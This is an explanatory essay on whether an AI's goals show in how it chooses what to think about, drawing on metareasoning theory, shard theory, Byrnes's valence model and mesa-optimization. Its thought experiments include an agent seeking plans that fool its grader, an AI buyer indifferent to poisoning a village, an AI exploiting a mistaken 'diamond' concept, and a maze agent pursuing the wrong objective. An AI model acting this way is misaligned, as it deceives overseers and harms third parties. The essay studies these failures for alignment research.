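# Do an AI's goals show in what it chooses to think about?

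## How an agent decides whether to think

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, a chess program, a delivery robot, or a language model that can use a computer. Choosing well usually takes thought, and thought takes time that the agent could spend acting or thinking about something else. So an agent has to decide which questions deserve thought, what kind of thought to give them, and when to stop. Researchers call this metareasoning. An agent's deliberation policy is the rule it follows to make these decisions, whether a programmer wrote the rule or training produced it.

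People usually judge an AI system's goals by its actions or the plans it settles on. Its deliberation policy, which is how it decides what to think about, is another source of evidence and possibly a better one. An agent that never asks whether its plan will hurt anyone may reveal more by that omission than by any plan it writes down. Do an AI's goals show in what it chooses to think about? If so, can developers shape those goals through the deliberation policy?

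### Thinking as an action with a price

In classical theories of rational choice, an agent never has to decide whether to think. The textbook "economic man", as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, knows every option, foresees every consequence and can solve whatever optimization problem remains. Thinking takes such an agent no time or effort, so it has no reason to limit how much it thinks. Actual machines fall far short of this ideal. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives the example of a chess program that is certain to find the right move eventually but may take 10^50 times too long.

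Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, studied these limits directly. A chooser who "satisfices", as Simon called it, sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the example of someone booking a hotel room for a conference, who wants to pay less than $150, stay within five miles, and have three stars and breakfast. They book the first room that meets these criteria, and may have skipped an excellent $100 room because it was six miles away. The choice is in a sense a mistake, but the method behind it may still be sensible. Simon came to judge behavior by the thinking behind it, and called it procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation".

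Satisficing lacks a general account of how high to set the bar, or of how much effort a decision deserves. The statistician I. J. Good supplied one by putting effort on the same scale as everything else the agent cares about. In his scheme, Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the effort involved, while Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) dates the distinction to 1952, and Good's proposal to guide a game-playing program's search this way to 1968. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits the decision analyst Matheson with a similar idea, also in 1968, that choosing what to compute is itself a decision problem that the theory of the value of information can solve.

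Under that theory, a fact's value depends on what decisions it might change. A traffic report is useless to a driver with only one road to take, but might be worth paying for if there are two. Computation can be valued in much the same way, even though a calculation only works out what the agent's knowledge already implied. An agent that has not had time to work this out still learns something from the result.

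Horvitz and colleagues worked through a medical case in which thinking longer can harm the patient. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer assistant must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. The longer it computes, the more precisely it can estimate the probability that she is in respiratory failure. Needless ventilation can mean weeks in hospital and a high risk of pneumonia. But if she is in respiratory failure, she may go into cardiac arrest without treatment, and the benefit of treatment shrinks the longer the assistant computes. At every moment it has to compare a recommendation now with a better-informed one later, and the value of each depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes would be for her.

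Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned such ideas into a method for search programs. Their 1989 paper, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treats each step of a search as a decision with its own utility, like an action in the world. Their 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*, develops the approach at length.

### The value of one computation

The central quantity is the value of computation: the expected improvement in a decision from a piece of thinking, minus what that thinking costs. In its simplest form, which looks one step ahead, it is

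VOC(c, b) = E[max_a U(a | b′)] − max_a U(a | b) − cost(c)

Here c is a computation the agent might run, such as simulating a plan or checking a fact, and b is what the agent believes now. U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a given those beliefs, so max_a U(a | b) is the utility the agent can expect if it stops thinking and takes the action that currently looks best. After the computation, the agent will hold some new belief b′. It can't know b′ in advance, so E averages over the possible results, with the agent picking the best action for each one. The last term is the time, energy or money the computation uses, expressed in the same units as utility.

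Because the maximum is taken inside the average, a computation can raise expected utility only if it might change which action is best. If the same action is best under every possible b′, the two expected utilities are equal, since a consistent agent's future beliefs average out to its present ones. The computation is then not worth the resources it uses, however interesting the result. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), which dates from the period of Russell's work with Wefald but went online much later, applies this to games. A position in the search tree is irrelevant, and the program need not look at it, if no change in the position's value could change which move the program regards as best.

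Russell's program keeps running whichever computation has the highest net value until none has a positive net value, and then makes the move that looks best. It played Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips only the branches it can prove won't affect its choice of move. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way. With alpha-beta searching to a depth of six moves, Russell's program won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions to alpha-beta's 4,640,323. Eight games are too few to settle which program plays better, but the sixty-fold reduction in search is less likely to be due to luck.

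When a computation improves an answer smoothly, a formula gives the best time to stop. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) considers a process whose answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds, so it improves quickly at first and then levels off. Each second of delay subtracts c from that value. The agent should stop when the answer's value is rising by only c per second, which happens at t = −ln(c/k)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, that is 9.16 seconds. If the penalty for delay doubles, the ideal time falls to 2.23 seconds. If the answer is worth twice as much and the penalty stays at 0.04, the same algebra gives about 16 seconds.

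### A check for harm to someone else

None of this has yet involved goals in the sense that worries people about AI. A small example with invented numbers brings them in.

An agent is choosing between two plans. Plan X is worth 10 to it but has a 10% chance of causing a harm of size 50 to a third party. Plan Y is safe and worth 8. The agent gives harm to others a weight w, which is 1 if it counts the harm in full and 0 if it ignores it. It can act at once, or first run a check that reveals for certain whether X would cause the harm.

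Without the check, X has an expected value of 10 − 5w. For an agent with w = 1 that is 5, so it would choose Y and get 8. If the agent runs the check, nine times in ten it finds that X is harmless and gets 10. Otherwise it chooses Y and gets 8. The average is 9.8, which is 1.8 more than without the check.

An agent with w = 0.2 already prefers X, which is worth 9 to it. The check is still somewhat useful, because if X does the harm, it is worth 10 − 0.2 × 50 = 0 to this agent, which would switch to Y. But checking raises the expected value by only 0.8, from 9 to 9.8. For an agent with w = 0, X is worth 10 whatever happens to the third party, so no result could change its choice, and the question of harm is irrelevant in Russell's technical sense.

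| Weight on harm (w) | Choice without the check | Value without the check | Value with the check | Gain | Net gain at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | 8 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | X | 9 | 9.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0 | X | 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 |

At a cost of 1, only the agent with w = 1 runs the check. All three agents know the same facts and apply the same formula, differing only in w, and none makes a mistake by its own standards. The weight affects the decision whether to think because U, the agent's utility, appears in the formula twice. Neither the careful agent nor the indifferent one therefore needs a separate instruction about whether to think about harm.

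For other weights, the check has no value up to w = 0.04, because the agent would choose X even if the harm were certain. Above that, its value rises as 5w − 0.2 until it reaches 1.8 at w = 0.4, and then stays there, so an agent with w = 10 values the check no more than one with w = 0.4. If checking costs 1, the agent checks only when w is above 0.24. That threshold changes with the cost and the 10% chance of harm, so inferring an agent's weight from a skipped check is harder than the calculation above.

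### When a single step looks worthless

The one-step formula is known to undervalue tests that are useful only in combination. Suppose the harm in the example could come about by either of two routes, with a 5% chance for each and never both. The agent has to test each route separately, and each test subtracts 0.5 from its payoff. The agent with w = 1 starts out favoring Y, and it stays with Y if the first test finds the harm. If the test finds nothing, the chance of harm drops to about 5.3% and the value of X rises to about 7.4, which is still less than the 8 it gets from Y. Since neither result would change the agent's choice, the formula gives the first test a value of −0.5, and the agent chooses Y without testing. But the two tests together amount to the full check, which gains 1.8, and they subtract slightly under 1 on average. By looking only one step ahead, the agent loses about 0.8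 in expected value.

The fault affects agents with different goals differently. An agent with w = 0.2 initially favors X, but bad news from the first test would change its choice, so the test has a one-step gain of 0.4. If each test reduced utility by 0.3, this agent would run it, while an agent that cares fully about harm would not. The agent that cares fully still does no damage, because it takes the safe plan, but ranking the two agents' concern about harm by how much they look into it would put them in the wrong order.

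In their 1989 paper, Russell and Wefald evaluate each computation as if it were the last. They show that this assumption is "untenable in general", although their Othello program did well with it. Hay and colleagues say it fails because an agent often needs more than one computation to change its mind about an action. They also prove that in any state where this one-step rule would compute, the best possible policy would too, so an agent that follows the rule may stop too soon but will never continue when it should stop.

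*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate ahead of a tornado and has time for only some of the available simulations. Failing to evacuate a city that is then hit is so bad that one reassuring simulation might not justify leaving people there, while two or more could. A rule that looks only one step ahead may therefore assign no value to the first simulation. The paper tests this one-step rule on a simpler task, in which an agent predicts one of two outcomes, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The agent may first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a deduction from its score for each. The paper's alternative rule scores each computation by a mixture of its one-step value and the value of knowing everything. It did 20.3% better than the one-step rule on average, and never fell more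 than 5.19% short of the optimum. These are toy problems, but the optimum is known exactly.

The full remedy is to value whole sequences of computations. A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each move. Hay and colleagues apply the model to thinking itself. In their meta-level decision process a state is the list of results that the agent has obtained so far. The agent can run another computation, which costs c and leads to a state with one more result in it, or it can stop. Stopping pays the expected utility of whichever action now looks best. The value of a deliberation policy is then

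V = E[−c·N + max_i μ_i(S_N)]

where N is the number of computations before the agent stops, S_N is the state it stops in, and μ_i(S_N) is the expected utility of action i in that state. In the example with two routes, a policy that maximizes V runs the first test, because the process credits that test with making the second one worthwhile. Callaway and colleagues define the value of computation in just this fuller sense, as the benefit of running c and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

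Hay and colleagues derive from the model that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information about the harm is worth 1.8 to the agent with w = 1, so at 0.5 per test it should expect to run at most 3.6 tests, even if hundreds are available. For the agent with w = 0 the limit is zero, so no sequence of checks on the third party's welfare is worth starting. The limit applies to averages, and an optimal agent can run many more tests in an unlucky case. If the evidence for and against keeps returning to a balance, the next piece is worth as much as the last one was.

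The model also shows that which option an agent should look into first can depend on the payoff of another option. In one example from Hay and colleagues, option 1 pays −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 pays 0.25 or 1.75, each with even odds, and option 3 pays a known amount. If the known amount is very low, the agent should look into option 1 first, because it would choose option 2 by default and bad news about option 2 alone would not change that. If the known amount is 1 instead, and options 1 and 2 stay the same, the agent should look into option 2 first, because bad news would now make it switch to option 3.

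Thinking about an action also differs from trying it out. Many Go programs choose which lines to simulate with methods from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler learns about slot machines by playing them. The gambler loses money by playing a poor machine, so bandit methods tend to avoid options that look bad. A Go program loses only computing time when it simulates a bad move. Hay and colleagues argue that the borrowed methods therefore explore unpromising options too little. They also argue that the methods don't specify when to stop, because their designers assumed that play would never end.

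### Who decides how long to decide?

Solving a meta-level decision process is itself a computation, and Russell and Subramanian point out that it is often harder than the original problem. The agent might therefore first have to think about whether to solve it, which starts a regress. Thorstad illustrates this with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The person has to choose a sum of money, but could first choose how to deliberate about the sum, and before that how to pick a way to deliberate, and so on with no logical stopping point.

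Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to end the regress. Some theorists prove that the series of decision problems converges to a limit, and have the agent take the best option there. Thorstad objects that such a limit, which may lie beyond infinitely many levels, is nothing like a problem that a limited mind faces. Jon Elster proposed that at some level the agent should take an option that is good enough and act. Thorstad replies that what counts as good enough is one more thing to deliberate about, so the regress continues. Thorstad instead judges each level by itself. People face perhaps the first few levels, and if they face a twelfth, the rational course there is probably to do nothing. On this view, someone can deliberate well and still act badly.

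Horvitz and Breese offer a more practical way out of this regress. They divide an agent's time into solving the problem, planning how to solve it, and a small constant for working out the division. If a known formula gives the best division, as with the stopping rule above, working it out takes the same short time on every problem, and the agent needs no further level of planning to control it. In the numerical case with 9.16 seconds of thought, they set the constant at 0.01 seconds. The method depends on someone having found the formula beforehand.

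Russell and Subramanian make a general principle out of finding it beforehand. They give up looking for the best action, or the best computation, and look for the best program. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better in its environment. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, write the definition compactly:

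P_opt = argmax over P in 𝒫_M of V(f(P, M), E, U)

𝒫_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, f(P, M) is the behavior that results when M runs program P, E is the environment, and V is the expected score of that behavior on the performance measure U. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard can be met. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) explains that a machine of finite speed and memory can run only a finite set of programs, and that one of them, or a small group of equivalent ones, outperforms the rest.

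The definition stops the regress by changing what the designer optimizes. A program scores worse if it spends so long on metareasoning that it acts late, or so little that it chooses badly. The score already accounts for every level of thought, so nothing above the program has to decide how long to think while it runs. If a crude rule like "stop after two seconds" does better over the agent's lifetime than a careful calculation, the bounded-optimal program uses the crude rule. A designer, evolution or a training process still has to find the program, and may well find a poor one, but the search happens once and serves every later decision. Russell and Subramanian's proof that such agents can be built covers only a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with an automated mail-sorting facility.

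Bounded optimality makes an agent's goals harder to find. U helps define the best program, but it need not appear in the program itself. The best program for an agent with w = 0 may contain no harm check, and someone reading the code would find neither a check nor a weight of zero. On a machine too slow for the check to be worth running, the best program for w = 1 would also contain no check and would just choose Y.

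### Limited minds, and models that think in writing

Cognitive scientists use the same mathematics to explain people. In resource-rational analysis, they assume that a mind makes the best use of its limited time and computing power, given its goals and beliefs, and then work out how it should think. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) contrasts the classical agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, with the resource-rational agent, which picks the computation c that maximizes max_a E[u(x)] − cost(c), where the expectation is taken under the estimate c produces. Griffiths uses this to explain why people look error-prone to psychologists and remarkably capable to computer scientists. Both impressions may come from a mind that uses very little computation and uses it well. For example, computers can solve any scrambled Rubik's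 cube in 20 moves or fewer using a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but their method fits in a short booklet.

In a similar contrast from chess, Callaway and colleagues cite figures of 200 million positions per second for IBM's Deep Blue and about three for Garry Kasparov, yet Deep Blue won their match only 3.5 to 2.5. Kasparov evidently made up for much of the difference in speed by choosing well which positions to look at. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, review more recent uses of the approach, which range from how people choose a strategy to how they plan. In one model of how people search for a half-remembered name, the feeling of knowing the name is evidence that further searching is worthwhile, and the absence of that feeling is a reason to give up. In all of this work, the analyst specifies the agent's goals and derives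 its thinking from them.

Researchers have to infer people's computations from response times, eye movements and choices. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, make some of this process visible. Anyone with access to the reasoning text, or chain of thought, can measure its length in tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. Each token takes time and money to produce, so tokens are a natural unit for the cost in the formula, and Oh and Gobet describe one project that trains a model on a reward with a penalty for each token. An observer can see a model use a few dozen tokens on one question and several thousand on another, and can often read what it used them for. The count leaves out whatever the network computes without writing it down. A long chain of thought also doesn't mean that the model chose well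 what to think about. Oh and Gobet cite a finding that models which start on a poor line of reasoning seldom recover, which lowers their performance by nearly 20%, and they suggest that current designs lack a stage for assessing a task before the reasoning begins.

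## The view that goals steer what an agent thinks about

The value-of-computation formula treats an agent's goals as a utility function, which scores whatever options the agent's thinking produces. Some researchers believe goals shape the thinking earlier, before there is a plan to score, by influencing which plans come to mind, which of them the agent develops, and which questions it asks about them. Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), argued for this in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022). Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to how advanced AI might work, reached a similar position from a model of human motivation.

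### Values as influences on decisions

In Turner's view, people value something if they have a "shard" for it, meaning an influence on their decisions that favors actions and plans leading to it in a range of situations. Someone who values candy might have a few thousand small rules that past rewards have built up. One makes them grab candy when they see it. Another makes them salivate at the word "candy" when they are hungry. A third makes getting candy the next subgoal of their planning when they are hungry, their blood sugar is low and a half-formed plan would put candy within reach. They would still value candy if they lost the salivation rule.

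Shard theory is the wider account of how such influences form. It draws on reinforcement learning, training that makes behavior more likely when it earns a numerical reward. The introductory entry *shard theory* explains that reward strengthens the circuits behind a shard, so the shard is more likely to act again in similar circumstances. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists nine main theses of the theory, including that active shards "bid for plans".

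Turner's argument about thinking follows from the definition. People decide what to think about next as well as what to do. Someone writing an essay may wonder whether five more minutes on a paragraph would improve it. They predict how those minutes would go, much as they would predict the result of crossing a road, and the values active at the time influence their choice. Wanting to learn may incline them to carry on, while concern for their health may incline them to go to bed. So if values influence decisions, and choosing the next thought is a decision, values influence which plans an agent ever considers.

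The premise about choosing thoughts does not hold for every machine, since a chess program with a fixed search order never chooses what to think about next. For agents that do choose, the earlier example of the harm check supports the same conclusion without shard theory. On Turner's account, though, the agent need not calculate anything. A habit of asking who might get hurt would be part of valuing other people's welfare, even if nothing in the agent assigned a weight to harm.

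Habits depend on circumstances, and Turner sees some safety in that. An otherwise kind man might become abusive whenever he and his wife stay at a particular vacation home. If he knows this about himself, he can avoid the house and try to change. But Charles Foster, whom Turner quotes, points out that an influence trained in one setting may be missing in another where people want it. An AI system that always checks for harm when it writes software might not do so when it negotiates a contract.

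### Value-child and evaluation-child

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. Turner calls the son "value-child" if she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and "evaluation-child" if she makes him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first the two behave much the same.

When an agent rates many options and picks the highest, it tends to pick one that it has overrated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose all plans are equally good and each rating is off by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The top rating among 10 plans is then too high by about 1.5 on average, among 1,000 by about 3.2, and among a million by about 4.9. Turner regards errors of this size as tolerable. Someone choosing between three research projects may pass over the best one because they were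 grumpy when they considered it, but the mistake will not be disastrous.

Rare, enormous errors are more dangerous. If one plan in a million is rated 1,000 too high, an agent that rates ten plans at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it, while an agent that rates all million plans will choose it.

Evaluation-child has a reason to look for plans that his mother would overrate. She is attracted to the gym teacher, so she overrates plans that involve spending time near the gym, and he starts hanging around there. In the extreme version, he discovers that some strange scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual eight or nine. To keep him working, she would need sound judgment about every plan he could think of. A standard remedy for the optimizer's curse is to distrust very high ratings in proportion to how unreliable they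 are. But that requires knowing how the ratings go wrong, and a wide enough search will also find plans for which this knowledge is wrong.

Value-child gains nothing by fooling his mother. Turner imagines a morning when the boy's friends start talking about a video game. The boy predicts that he will daydream about the game in math. This bothers him because he cares about working hard, so he asks himself what would cause the daydreaming. He realizes it is the conversation, asks a friend about a homework problem, and walks away. His goal of working hard prompts him to ask that question before he has any plan to rate.

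### Why an agent might avoid fooling itself

Value-child could still fool himself, since he has to judge somehow whether a plan involves hard work. Turner answers with the example of an AI that wants to make diamonds and can think about its own thinking. It could look for better ways to synthesize diamonds, or it could imagine, in detail, a hostile superintelligence that persuades it that some worthless plan would produce a fortune in diamonds. If the AI examined the worthless plan, it would give the plan the highest rating its software can store. But it first has to decide whether to examine the plan, and it predicts that doing so would lead to few diamonds. In Turner's illustration, the AI rates examining the plan at −1, so it works on synthesis instead.

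Turner doesn't put this as a formula, but it exposes an assumption in the one-step value of computation. There the agent scores the result of a computation by U(a | b′), its estimate after the computation, and this makes sense only if it trusts its later beliefs. Suppose research on synthesis would yield 100 diamonds, while the deceptive plan would yield none but leave the agent believing in a million. By the agent's later belief, examining the deceptive plan is worth a million diamonds. By its present belief, it is worth nothing. An agent that foresees being fooled needs

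VOC(c, b) = E[U(a′ | b, r)] − max_a U(a | b) − cost(c)

where r is the result of the computation, a′ is the action the agent would take after seeing it, and the agent judges a′ by what it now thinks r would show. If the computation is trustworthy, this equals the original formula.

The protection covers only errors the agent can foresee. Turner grants that the agent may predict badly or come across a deceptive plan by accident, but claims that, unlike evaluation-child, it has no reason to look for one.

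### A planning loop in code

An appendix to the post sketches such an agent in code, though Turner warns that much is missing. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. A world model predicts the consequences, and a function called diamondShard rates them. The world model then generates five changes to the plan. The agent predicts the consequences of each change and keeps it if the rating goes up. After each batch, the agent executes the plan, which can include running another search by a different method. If that doesn't finish the job, the world model generates five more changes.

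The printed code contains an error. It predicts the consequences of the old plan a second time, when the comments make clear that it should predict those of the changed plan. So with a consistent world model, no change would ever raise the rating.

The diamondShard function affects what the agent thinks about in two ways. Each accepted change becomes part of the starting point for the next five suggestions, so the agent is unlikely to explore plans that build on a rejected idea. The function also helps choose which searches to run, since a plan can include a search, such as one for research that would improve diamond synthesis. The sketch is incomplete as a deliberation policy because it doesn't account for the resources that thinking uses, and the number of suggestions is always five.

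Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this looks like an ordinary planner. He asked why the loop, which searches for plans that get a high output from diamondShard, isn't doing what evaluation-child does. Turner answered that evaluation-child wants high ratings for their own sake, while the diamond agent only uses ratings to find diamonds.

Turner also argued that the two agents would think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman make different suggestions, and judge suggestions differently, because they have spent years learning about different things. Similarly, an AI that earned its rewards by making a grader output high numbers would come to suggest studying the grader's code. Turner would be surprised if an AI that had earned its rewards with diamonds suggested this.

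Shah agreed with most of this but didn't think it made Turner's design safer. If the suggestions depend on which thoughts were rewarded in the past, then an argument for safety has to be about that history, and Turner's was mostly about the structure of the finished agent. Turner also tried several definitions of an agent that optimizes a grader and found none of them sufficient. Shah's objection is a good one about safety, but the exchange strengthens the case that goals show in thinking. Two agents with identical diamondShard functions could still behave differently if different suggestions reached them, and someone who inspected only the rating function would miss the difference.

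### How thoughts survive in the brain

Turner's diamond agent predicts where a line of thought will lead before following it. Byrnes describes a simpler mechanism, in which the brain drops unpromising thoughts as they come up. His example in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023) is the thought "I could open the window right now". Byrnes proposes that a single brain signal, which he calls valence, determines what happens next. If valence is positive, the thought stays active and grows stronger, and may lead to standing up or to further thoughts about the window. If it is negative, the brain discards the thought and looks, partly at random, for another.

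Byrnes compares this to how a bacterium swims. It keeps moving in the same direction while things are going well, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random one. Byrnes guesses that human valence descends from a similar control signal in worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago.

A thought can have positive valence in this sense even if the activity is unpleasant. Walking upstairs for a sweater may be no fun, but the thought of getting the sweater is motivating because it includes the prospect of being warm. The same activity can also have different valences depending on how it is described. Someone may be drawn to the thought of going to the gym to keep a New Year's resolution, but not to the thought of going to the loud, cold, smelly gym. What they do can therefore depend on which description occurs to them.

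This is Byrnes's own theory of the brain, not settled neuroscience. Part of it is close to true by definition. If someone does something they dread, Byrnes counts whatever finally moved them as positive valence, so examples of reluctant action can't refute the theory. The substantive claim is that the same signal, valence, keeps thoughts in mind and lets them turn into action.

Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, uses the model to explain motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes influence what they conclude. Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the ending "and then the coconut will be open" in mind while trying out ways to get there. That ending makes every thought along the way appealing, so they keep going. An engineer looking for flaws in a new widget has to keep "and then the widget will fail" in mind. That ending makes every thought connected with it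 unappealing, so the engineer is inclined to stop at the slightest excuse. Byrnes suggests that this is why organizations often give the job of finding flaws to a separate team, whose members want the plan to fail.

Wishes also affect beliefs by influencing which evidence people look at. Nobody who sees that their wallet is empty can make themselves believe it is full of cash. But someone who would hate to give up an opinion may never read a good argument against it, because they predict that it might make them doubt the opinion. Byrnes suspects that any practical AI able to direct its own thinking and learning would be prone to this kind of avoidance to some extent, so it is worth testing for in language models.

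This makes it harder to infer an agent's goals from its thoughts. In the earlier calculation, only the agent that cared fully about harm to others ran the check. In Byrnes's model, someone who cares might avoid the check because "and then someone gets hurt" is a painful thought. A skipped check could therefore mean either indifference or dread. Byrnes thinks people can overcome this tendency by learning to find the search for their own errors less unpleasant, or even attractive. People learn this readily when their errors quickly affect them. For example, few people fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. People may never learn it from errors that affect only others.

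Byrnes grants one clear exception to the rule that unappealing thoughts disappear. A parent whose child has missed curfew imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. If the parent's brain kept only appealing thoughts, these thoughts would imply that the parent secretly wants the child to be in danger. Byrnes thinks that may be true in rare cases but is usually wrong, and attributes the rumination to involuntary attention, a separate mechanism that also makes it nearly impossible to think about anything but a bad itch. The brain keeps discarding the thought, but while the parent is anxious, only similar thoughts can replace it. The rumination still shows what matters to the parent, but not what the parent wants to happen.

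### Two buyers, one contract

An invented example shows why a plan alone can mislead. A company asks two AI purchasing agents, Buyer 1 and Buyer 2, to arrange a year's supply of solvent. Supplier A quotes $100,000 and supplier B quotes $108,000 for the same quality and delivery. Buyer 1 compares the offers and picks A. Buyer 2 also asks where each supplier's waste goes and who lives nearby, checks the permits, finds nothing wrong, and picks A as well. The two contracts are identical, so Buyer 2's extra checks seem to have been a waste of time.

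The following year, supplier C offers the same solvent for $94,000. C can charge this because it dumps its waste into a river that supplies a village with drinking water. Buyer 1 compares the offers and signs with C. Buyer 2 asks about waste again, discovers the dumping, and stays with A. Someone reading a record of the buyers' questions from the first year could have found a hint of this difference that was missing from the contracts.

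Suppose an overseer gives even odds that a buyer cares about third parties, and believes that a buyer that cares would ask about waste 80% of the time and an indifferent one 20%. The odds that the buyer cares rise to 4 to 1 if it asks and fall to 1 to 4 if it doesn't. The first contract doesn't change the odds, because either kind of buyer would have signed it.

The 20% matters because Buyer 2 might care only about fines. Avoiding harm would then be an instrumental goal, which an agent wants as a means to something else. Buyer 2 would stop asking about waste wherever the company faced no penalty. Buyer 1's silence is ambiguous too. If its programmers had restricted it to suppliers with environmental certification, it could turn C down without thinking about the village. The questions are better evidence than the contract in this example, but an overseer would need to see several cases to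 know the reasons for them.

### When people override their habits

One commenter on Turner's post accepts this view for most people most of the time, but says it fails for people at their most strategic. Suppose value-child goes to live with his grandmother on a tropical island and has to study by video. He no longer has the classroom and teachers that triggered his good habits. His grandmother bakes cakes and never disciplines him, the ocean is outside, and he can put the lectures off forever. If his values were only habits, he would get little done until he had slowly formed new ones. But he can make hard work an explicit goal on the first day, predict what will distract him, and plan around it.

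The commenter adds the example of a man who dislikes spiders and bets that he can spend a night in a haunted house. He never pictures the night in detail, so he doesn't think of spiders, and his dislike of them doesn't affect his plan. If he had put his dislike into words as a rule, he could have checked every plan for spiders before agreeing to it. The commenter expects advanced AI systems to work out what their habits are for, combine the results into a single goal, and pursue that goal everywhere. The combined goal might be surprising. For example, a kind person who turns all their kindnesses into one theory of the greatest good may end up doing terrible things for it.

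Another commenter replies that explicit goals don't free value-child from his values. Something in him had to favor making hard work his goal, and has to keep it in mind afterwards. Likewise, if the man checks his plan and finds that it involves spiders, he will carry on with it unless he also dislikes them. The same commenter doubts that people or AI systems contain a separate planner, and thinks that planning is the same learned habits running repeatedly, each thought prompting the next. The first commenter believes that a separate planner does exist and works in much the same way whatever the goal. This is the idea behind retargetable search, a search procedure that an agent can point at many goals without rebuilding it.

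The reply shows that values still underlie explicit goals. But the objection is right that watching an agent's habits in familiar surroundings may not reveal what it will think about once it starts pursuing a goal deliberately. Both commenters agree that if the man never asks about spiders, his dislike of them can't affect the plan.

### A planner can still contain a grader

Byrnes also replied to Turner, objecting to the contrast between having values and having a part that grades plans. Byrnes argued that a grader could consist of a billion patterns, each with a score, and rate a plan by a weighted average of the patterns it resembles. Deleting a few patterns would do no more damage than deleting the candy lover's salivation rule. Byrnes concluded that Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change and that have to rate an enormous range of plans. Turner blamed unclear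 writing for much of the disagreement and later clarified that there is nothing wrong with using a grader the way a person does when they think of five ways to spend the day with their brother and choose the one that sounds most fun. The problem arises when a high grade is the agent's main or only goal.

Byrnes's other objection is more serious for developers. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to value diamonds, and it learns a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. It may then find a clever way to make huge numbers of things that it considers diamonds and the programmer doesn't. The programmer would see this as an exploit, just as if the AI had fooled a grader, but the AI would see it as a good plan. Turner's reflective agent protects whatever values it has, including any its developers got wrong, so it would not avoid a plan that is good by those values.

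## The view that goals lie in what the search aims at

An AI with a slightly wrong idea of what a diamond is may ask good questions and check its plans carefully, yet still plan for the wrong target. Some researchers therefore say that an agent's goal is whatever its search aims at, and treat its habits of thought as a means of reaching it. If they are right, developers should find and correct the target, and needn't worry much about how the agent decides what to think about.

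### Objectives that nobody wrote

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how a trained system could come to have an objective of its own. It calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, so it is not an optimizer, although its designer was.

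Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through settings of a network's parameters (the numbers that determine what the network does) for ones that score well on an objective the developers chose. The resulting network may sometimes carry out a search itself. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and the objective it uses its mesa-objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training.

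In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door it meets in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things get the same reward. Their behavior differs only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, where the second agent navigates competently to a red object instead of a door. Watching the two agents think during training might not distinguish them either, because both could use the same procedure for finding a path and examine the same squares in the same order, and differ only in how they represent the target.

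Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the training objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the developers want.

Not every trained network would have a mesa-objective, since training can also produce a collection of habits that work without any search. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when search pays:

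x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x]

P is the amount of optimization that training supplies, in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. N is the number of situations that each need a different policy. The network itself does x bits of search in each situation it faces, and f(x) is the training needed to make it capable of that. The rest of the training tunes habits and has to be divided among all N situations.

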